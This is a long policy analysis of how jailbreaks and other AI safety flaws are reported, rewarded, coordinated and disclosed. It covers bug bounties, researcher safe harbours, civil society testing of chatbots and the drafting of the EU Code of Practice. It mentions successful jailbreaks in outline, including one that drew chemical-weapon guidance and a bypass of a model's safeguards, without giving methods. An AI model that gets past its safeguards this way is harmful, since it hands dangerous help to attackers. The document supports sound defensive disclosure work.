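A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful questions, first needs to record enough detail for the company to reproduce it. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said they needed to know which model and version the researcher used, how they accessed it and where they were. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

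The next problem is where to send the report. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for jailbreaks. Both companies pay for some discoveries through bug bounties, a long-established practice in computer security, but with conditions:

- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They can't discuss a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.
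- The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers problems such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns, also under an NDA.
- Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking, opened in summer 2026 for its Fable 5 model, pays nothing but needs no NDA. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

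Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and received no acknowledgement. They could report a single bad answer but found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

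Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. The two critics therefore go slightly too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving weapons. The policy promises a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, but these promises are written for ordinary security flaws, and it is unclear whether they cover a jailbreak sent to that address.

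Once the report reaches the right team, the company reproduces the jailbreak and decides how serious it is. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking. It uses the same four criteria as the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) draft. The score depends on what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody had a tool to find the flaw. Today the jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects it. Reviewers can raise the calculated score but not lower it. This limits a company's ability to play down a finding, although the company still chooses the numbers that go into the calculation.

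In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reproduced the findings and judged them minor because weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the model returned on 1 July.

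That took under three weeks, but the circumstances were unusual. The researchers worked for one of the world's largest companies, and the government had taken the product off the market. Barton-Cooper had neither advantage when reporting to SpaceXAI. Even Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, says companies dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

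### Why terms of service deter testing

A developer's usage policy typically forbids attempts to get past safeguards, so jailbreak research usually breaks it. The terms of service let the developer close the account of anyone who tries, or sue them. These rules are meant to stop criminals, but a biologist checking whether a model reveals dangerous methods has to type much the same prompts.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work. The company gave no refunds, so such suspensions could soon cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers could also face civil suits under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. When the *New York Times* sued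 OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

It is hard to know how much research this prevents. The 2024 paper relies on informal conversations among people who already do such work, and it acknowledges that this leaves out anyone who gave up. It also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a single suspension could disrupt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Some researchers had responded to this risk by studying milder problems or sharing results only with close contacts.

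### The safe-harbour proposal

The paper proposes that developers promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith, would waive the terms of service that forbid their work and would speak up for them if somebody else sued. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal against suspensions. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

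The most important change in the proposal is that companies would no longer be the only judges of what counts as good faith, because researchers could justify their conduct in court. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to themselves, so their safe harbours protected a researcher only as long as the company wished. A company's promise would still not protect anyone from prosecution. Generating certain illegal images is a crime in some places even as a test, so the paper calls for separate guidance from governments.

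The protection covers only people who followed the rules, so a criminal who posed as a researcher and sold a jailbreak would not be protected. This condition works less well for account bans than for lawsuits, which come afterwards, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while they are still asking about nerve agents. The paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help, although a company could still choose only partners it liked.

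Stanford CRFM's follow-up proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It calls for a standard report form and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass each report to every affected company. The same researchers wanted disclosure rules to cover safety problems as well as the security flaws that existing programmes were designed for.

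Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 paper and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though its limits remained unclear. Anthropic began testing payments for reports of universal jailbreaks in August 2024, when no company had a formal process to pay people for reporting safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

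In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Those that do promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. As of 7 May 2026, Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne did not mention adopting the safe harbour and still gave the company "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith.

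### Flaws that several companies share

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, because developers train similar systems on similar data. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. If the researcher has signed an NDA with one company, it may be unclear whether they can warn the others. A coordinator would take one report, alert all the affected companies at once and set a publication date, so that no company exposed the others by publishing first.

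FLARE-AI, the tool that Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, handles the first part of that job. Someone reporting a flaw answers at least six questions and gets a standard report and a list of developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it. At launch, the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations. People still have to judge how serious a flaw is and follow up with any company that ignores it.

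The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is the most experienced candidate. It has coordinated fixes for software flaws among competing companies since 1988, and two people from CERT helped write the FLARE-AI paper. CERT's independence from AI developers is a considerable advantage, but judging a biological jailbreak would require specialists and very secure storage.

The FMF already has a confidential channel and members who use it, but it depends on their fees and might hesitate to publish that one of them was slow to fix a flaw. It would also need to bring in developers outside its membership. A third option is a clearinghouse that works closely with government, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes for evidence of dangerous abilities. Officials could alert hospitals or infrastructure operators, but some researchers would be wary of sending a working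 jailbreak to a body linked to intelligence agencies.

CERT looks like the best starting point for a coordinator, with outside specialists to grade the flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such a coordinator to pay researchers with developers' money, and to publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support disclosure programmes but warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

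### The AI Safety Fund

Developers also pay for outside research. The largest joint effort described by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with money from the FMF's four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The FMF's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, while its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives $12 million.

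The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in late 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. These recipients include Apollo Research, FAR.AI, the University of Toronto and Morgan State University. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers.

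Some of the results are useful outside the companies too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed a test of 322 questions, many with photographs, on solving practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which it was withholding pending a review of whether they could help an attacker.

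The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund. The FMF took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The FMF's latest annual report lists a board of six executives, one from each member company, so the fund is now less independent of its corporate donors. The last open call for proposals closed in January 2025. Published figures suggest that no more than about $3 million is left, which the FMF plans to spend on "narrowly-scoped" projects.

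### Whether company support biases findings

Evidence from medicine gives grounds for concern. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since a drug company may design the trial it pays for, whereas applicants to the AI Safety Fund propose their own projects. The evidence from AI research is weaker. The 2024 safe-harbour paper reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes, but this doesn't show whether those who got in wrote more favourable papers.

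Funders can influence which subjects researchers study without changing any result. None of the 11 project titles in the fund's second round mentions fraud, children or discrimination. Most concern biology, hacking or AI agents, much like the FMF's own work. These are serious subjects, but a researcher who wants to study how chatbots help scammers would have to look elsewhere for funding.

Access may influence researchers more than money does. Apollo Research and FAR.AI have both received grants from the fund and tested models for developers. Organisations that do this testing need companies to keep inviting them back, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. FAR.AI's chief executive nevertheless co-wrote the August 2026 attack on the companies' reporting channels, so support does not always prevent public criticism. A doctoral student who depends on a single company might find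 it harder to be so blunt.

Confidentiality terms are the clearest problem, because they can distort the public record even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 20 people test a model under an NDA and three of them break its safeguards. If the company announces that 17 people failed, and the NDA prevents the other three from speaking, the public gets a true but misleading account. Companies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they argue that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and to warn governments and other affected developers before then. This would keep dangerous details secret without letting a company hide that its safeguards had failed.

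Pooled funding is a partial remedy. When several companies and charities share the cost, a researcher who embarrasses one donor is less likely to lose the whole grant. But pooling does little about interests the companies have in common, such as avoiding expensive regulation. An independent panel that chose the projects and published its reasons would do more, and could restore some of the fund's original independence.

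A guaranteed right to publish would change little in OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programmes, where neither company claims a veto over publication. It would matter more for bounties and early access, but only if companies couldn't retaliate by refusing access next time. The 2024 proposal addresses this with a clause in which developers would promise not to limit research on the grounds that it might be "against the interests of our company".

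## How civil society groups take part

Civil society groups more often start with the people a model affects, such as abused children, voters, or writers whose books went into the training data, than academics and security researchers, who mostly start with the model. The groups advise companies, exchange information about abuse with them, test finished products and comment on draft rules. Their influence varies widely between these roles, and the best measure is what a company or government did differently afterwards.

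### Advising companies on child safety

On 23 April 2024 two American nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, announced child-safety principles that they had agreed on with AI companies. Thorn builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human works to strengthen the field of responsible technology. Thorn (2024) named nine signatories: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, have also committed to the principles.

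The companies made promises about three stages of a model's life:

- **Develop:** keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data, report any they confirm, and test for misuse while building the model.
- **Deploy:** evaluate a model for child safety before releasing it, and guard the finished product against abusive use.
- **Maintain:** keep responding to new risks, stop their services from spreading harmful tools, and invest in research.

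The first promise shows how specialists can identify risks that a company might miss. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two, even if the company has deleted illegal images from the training data. The signatories therefore promised to address that mixture as well as the illegal images.

They also agreed to report their progress regularly. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers all eleven companies for the year to April 2025. Each company could answer Thorn's survey, point to a report it had already published, or both. A year after signing, Anthropic reported that it was still setting up a system to keep known abuse images out of its training data, though it had released no models that produce images, video or audio. Google had found CSAM in some datasets before training and reported it. Mistral AI would not disclose how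 well its filters performed.

Thorn did not check any of these answers. It compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. It found no gaps on training data for Civitai or Invoke, which is unsurprising because neither trains its own models. The report has no such comparison for Anthropic, Google, Meta or Mistral AI, which do train their own models.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a shorter review, reports that hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content were blocked and that platforms removed hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery. These results also rest partly on the companies' own data, and some of the work might have happened without the principles. Thorn also reports that almost no openly released models mark their output to show where it came from, and that it had yet to see meaningful measures to stop people using AI agents to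 automate sexual blackmail.

The principles have led competitors to answer the same questions in public, but companies face no penalty for breaking them, and Meta (2024) accepted them "to be applied as appropriate". Thorn also has an interest of its own, since it supplies the kind of specialised detection tools it urges companies to use.

### Exchanging signals of abuse

The exchange of information about child abuse is much older than generative AI, and part of it is compulsory. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes how the system works:

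1. A company finds a suspected abuse image and sends it to NCMEC with what it knows about the user.
2. NCMEC labels the file, tries to establish where the offence took place, and makes the report available to the police there.
3. Analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, so a company can recognise a copy without storing the picture.
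4. Companies that choose to use the list compare it with the files on their systems and report any matches. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.
5. NCMEC also asks companies to take down particular images. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.

Hashes work well for cleaning training data, where much of the abusive material is likely to be old. They are less useful against newly generated images, which will not be on the list until someone has found and reviewed them.

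Lantern, a programme of the industry's Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals about people as well as files. If a games company bans an adult for grooming a child, it can pass on the account details, and a messaging company can check whether the same person uses its service. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions took part that year and shared nearly a million signals. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. The published summary has no separate figure for generative AI.

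The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had scanned data meant for training models and found possible child sexual abuse material. Those reports contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. Without them, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is roughly six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times.

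Of those 400,000 reports, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. This figure still counts reports, so it rises when companies look harder as well as when abuse increases. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated material since 2023, including some whose existing abuse images offenders had altered.

The Amazon figure misled people for months. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information", The Star reported in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) partly blames NCMEC's reporting form. The form had one box for anything involving generative AI, so a report of an old photograph found in training data looked the same as a report of a newly generated image. A more detailed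 form could have prevented the confusion with little effort.

NCMEC presses for better reports by naming the companies that send poor ones. Its list for 2025 has 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke and xAI. More than half of each company's reports lacked enough information to locate the offence. In early 2026, NCMEC saw "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon AI Services, xAI and the dating app Grindr. It also raises such problems with companies directly, so the public list may not be the cause. Still, its reports now lead to more usable referrals to the police, a more concrete result than any in the Thorn progress reports.

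### Testing chatbots on voting questions

Civil society groups can test a public product without the company's cooperation. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots and AI search tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) answered voters' questions. The consultancy Dewey Square Group did the research, which covered voting rules, candidates' backgrounds and policies, controversies and likely winners, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

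| What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Voting-logistics answers that were wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Voting-logistics answers with errors that could cost someone a vote, for example through a missed deadline | 5.9% |
| Answers to all questions with at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Answers to all questions with a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting logistics, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When the researchers asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

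Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. This is a fair point, because a voter using the ordinary app might have got a better answer. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found them comparable. If Anthropic ran the same questions through the website and published the results, readers could judge who was right. Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them, but in the statement NPR quoted, it did not specify what had changed.

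Error rates also depend on who measures them. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbots' answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Its questions and its definition of an error may have been stricter, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots. But both studies found mistakes about deadlines, which are easy to verify and fix.

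One fix is for a civil society group to supply voting information to a chatbot, so that it doesn't rely on whatever it finds online. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, compiles this information with state and local officials and keeps it up to date. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that the group's information was available in ChatGPT across the United States. This changed what voters see, but only two weeks before polling day.

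A test by the campaign group Common Sense Media led to a similar argument about method. Its researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. They found that long conversations about suicide or self-harm rarely triggered the promised alerts to parents. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reported that OpenAI said most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI's records should show when the controls became active on the test accounts, and the researchers have asked the company to share data.

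Common Sense Media has had more influence through legislation. It sponsored Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026. From July 2027 the law will set requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. OpenAI endorsed the law.

### Consultation on the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets the reporting deadlines for serious incidents, went through the largest of these consultations. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. They had to apply between 30 July and 25 August 2024, and the AI Office checked their eligibility. Participants joined one or more of four working groups and could comment on each draft in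 writing. The drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the Commission.

Companies that build general-purpose models also got private workshops with the people leading the drafting. The European Commission said in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that this was because the Code was mainly addressed to those companies. The Commission promised to send minutes to all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that participants never received them.

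The investigation found that civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak. They could not unmute themselves in working-group meetings. Instead, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were possible.

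By then the text had moved towards the companies on several points.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Companies must carry out checks | Companies make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
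| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | A ban | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical words. The shared wording is strong evidence that they coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters heard from many others and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to relax its rules. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants protested that the third draft had also made measures on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

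Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part on equal terms and by the same routes (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of workshops for model developers "in addition to" the general meetings. Its original explanation was better. The companies that have to follow a rule often know best whether it is workable, so it makes sense to ask them. But that doesn't justify withholding the minutes or leaving the civil society workshop until the end.

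*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. People involved in the process told the investigators that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, the channel civil society groups depended on most. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

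The final Code of July 2025 gave both civil society groups and companies some of what they wanted. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while companies had won "important concessions". Thorn says its input helped to get CSAM treated as a systemic risk and to make companies document how they remove it from training data. If so, civil society groups recovered some of what they had lost in the third draft. But Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than the initial text. Overall, the companies seem to have gained more.

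### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a permanent forum, unlike a consultation, which ends when the rules are finished. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a nonprofit in 2016, and it brings companies together with academics, media organisations and civil society groups. It mainly produces voluntary guidelines, such as its 2023 framework on AI-generated media, which OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group Witness supported. Supporters later published case studies of how they had applied the framework.

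Permanent membership lets a small group raise a concern before a company has settled its policy, but the company doesn't have to act on it. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It left before the Partnership introduced its framework on AI-generated media, which did get companies to explain some of their decisions publicly. But the Partnership can't enforce its guidelines, and a group that resigns loses its seat with little effect on the companies.

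### Money, time, secrecy and distance

Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the entire drafting of the EU's AI code of practice. The five largest technology companies, by contrast, spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Even groups that praised the drafting process as inclusive found its speed and technical demands a barrier, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Some groups gave up, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence made the process look more legitimate.

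Industry funding can ease the shortage of staff, but it puts groups' independence at some risk. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board, gives it cloud-computing credits worth millions of dollars, and supports Thorn in the same way. NCMEC nevertheless criticised Amazon publicly, and Common Sense Media's testing institute, which is partly industry-funded, rated OpenAI's product for teenagers an "Unacceptable Risk". Industry support therefore doesn't always prevent public criticism, though it is harder to know about criticism that a group decided not to publish.

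Confidentiality makes influence hard to trace. A charity that advises a company under a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to tell its supporters whether the company took the advice. The EU workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Corporate Europe Observatory could connect Google and Microsoft to a particular change only because it had seen their confidential lobbying papers. Child safety groups also face a legal obstacle, because the law restricts who may handle abuse material, even for testing. Thorn wants governments and companies to set up lawful arrangements for outside testers.

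Groups outside rich countries have the least influence. In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. But NCMEC, which designs the reporting form, is an American nonprofit, and American and European groups led the work on the child-safety principles and the campaign over the EU Code. The chatbot test covered only American elections. The Peruvian schools that Russian operators deceived had no obvious equivalent of the CyberTipline to contact.

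The AI Office held its meetings online, which saved groups the cost of travel, but each draft still required weeks of their work. Paying smaller groups for that time and translating the drafts would help more. Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people trying to remove explicit images of themselves as children, is already available in 36 languages.

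## What developers can responsibly disclose, and to whom

A charity that helps fraud victims and an agency that protects hospitals need different information from a developer, and some of what a developer knows would help an attacker more than either of them. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. A report that contains no new technique can still create an attention hazard by pointing attackers to an idea they might have overlooked.

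Both hazards are real, but a company can also use them as an excuse to withhold embarrassing test results. If it says the results are too dangerous to publish, few outsiders can dispute that. A developer therefore needs a way of deciding what to release that it could defend to someone who had seen the material.

### Five questions to ask first

Published guidance and long practice in computer security suggest these questions:

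1. Who could use the information to reduce harm, and what would they do with it?
2. Who could use it to cause harm, and what else would they still need?
3. How much does it add to what is already public?
4. Would a summary or a delay keep most of the benefit?
5. Does any law require the company to disclose it, or forbid that?

Suppose a developer finds that its model can help a novice fix a failed virus experiment. If they knew, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers more strictly and health agencies could prepare. Attackers could learn of the finding too, but if the model is already on sale, they can discover the same thing by asking it. Publishing the general finding adds little danger, but publishing a list of the questions the model answered best would save an attacker a lot of work. So the developer can publish the finding, describe its safeguards and give the full record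 to a government testing centre.

The third question is the easiest to get wrong. A document can be dangerous even if every fact in it is already public, because somebody has found the facts, checked them and put them in order. The opposite mistake is to withhold something anyone could discover in an afternoon, which mainly protects the company's reputation.

A company's default in unclear cases also matters. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests is openly precautionary, advising companies to share information more widely only if they are highly confident that this will not create a hazard. That default suits information about pathogens, where one mistake could kill a great many people, but it works badly for break-ins, as OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare intrusion showed.

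Applying the questions to the five main kinds of safety information gives roughly these answers. "Vetted researchers" here means people whose identity, purpose and security arrangements someone has checked.

| | The public | Vetted researchers | Other developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, methods in outline, limitations, a redacted example | Detailed methods and analysis | Detailed methods, and test questions where secure | Everything, including results for unreleased models |
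| Details of dangerous capabilities | That the ability exists, how serious it is, what the company has done | What they need to study defences | Enough to test their own models | Full detail, for agencies that can act on it |
| Unrepaired flaws | Details after a fix or a deadline; an earlier warning if people can protect themselves | Details, if they are helping to test the fix | Details, if their models may share the flaw | Details, if the flaw threatens public safety or critical systems |
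| Data on malicious users | Methods, fake organisations, websites | Patterns of activity with personal details removed | Technical traces that identify the same operators | Identities, where the law allows |
| Security measures | Which protections exist and who has checked them | Auditors' findings, in confidence | Lessons from attacks | Full assessments, in confidence |

### Test results

The FMF's brief sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. The first can be made public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and important suppliers. The third stays with those responsible for protecting the model, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

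*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the public report itself, and covers chemical as well as biological tests. It has 28 criteria, refined with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The two documents overlap a good deal but differ on some important details.

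| Information | FMF tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Research question and general field are public; the full scenario goes to trusted networks | The report must describe the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the ability that would help |
| Example questions | Public, with hazardous details removed | At least one with an answer, redacted if necessary, and a note on whether it is typical |
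| How the test works | Public in outline, or in full for a test that is already public; otherwise the detail goes to trusted networks | Number and format of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how |
| How testers got the best out of the model | Trusted networks | The report must describe the techniques and any safeguards that were active |
| Results | Main findings are public; detailed analysis goes to trusted networks | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and a comparison with people or a reason for having none |
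| Interpretation | General risk level and the study's limitations are public | Which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability, and any notable disagreement |
| Specific flaws and training data | Private | No criterion asks for them |

One of STREAM's example answers shows why the interpretation matters. A developer gives its model a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which novices with some university science score 60%. Before running the test, the developer records that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has that skill, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. Recording the threshold in advance prevents the developer from changing it after an awkward result.

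Another example shows how much a report can reveal about a dangerous question. The pathogen and the procedure are blacked out, but a reader can still see that the question asks for genetic targets, a step-by-step procedure and a way to check that a modification has worked, and that its difficulty is about average. Nobody could use these details in a laboratory, but they are enough for a biologist to judge whether the test was a serious one.

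If even that would reveal too much, a developer can leave out the sensitive detail without losing credit under STREAM, provided it has given the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. This is the most useful idea in either document, because readers can rely on a named outsider who has seen the evidence instead of on the company's word. It depends on finding an outsider who is competent and doesn't need the company's goodwill.

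The main disagreement is over elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. The Frontier Model Forum keeps most of these details within trusted networks because they could show an attacker how to improve a model's answers, though it concedes that many experts wanted them published. It suggests companies could publish the number of hours testers spent, which seems a sensible minimum.

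Earlier research found that companies' published reports gave little detail about elicitation and few example questions. The FMF's tiers partly excuse the lack of detail about elicitation, but there is very little excuse for the lack of example questions, because redacted examples belong in the public tier.

A less obvious weakness of the tiers is that the public learns least about the most dangerous models, for which an outsider's statement would be most valuable. Many of the classifications depend on the test result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, whereas some experts want more openness than usual when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense as a way of limiting hazards, since a test that finds nothing reveals little that could be dangerous.

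STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for candidly describing a bad test. That is still better than a bad test nobody can examine. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

### Details of dangerous capabilities

A developer can sometimes publish a model's test score safely even if the answers would be dangerous to release. The public needs to know that a model has a dangerous ability, roughly how much it would help someone trying to cause harm, and what the developer has done about it. Rival developers need enough detail to test their own models. Government specialists may need the answers themselves, because a plausible account of how to make a weapon can contain errors that only people with secret knowledge would notice.

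For material between these levels, the Frontier Model Forum proposes restricted distribution. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it planned to give the wider safety field access to tools and other resources that were too hazardous to release publicly. It did not say who would qualify, which is the hard part. If too few people have access, some who could build defences won't see the material, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

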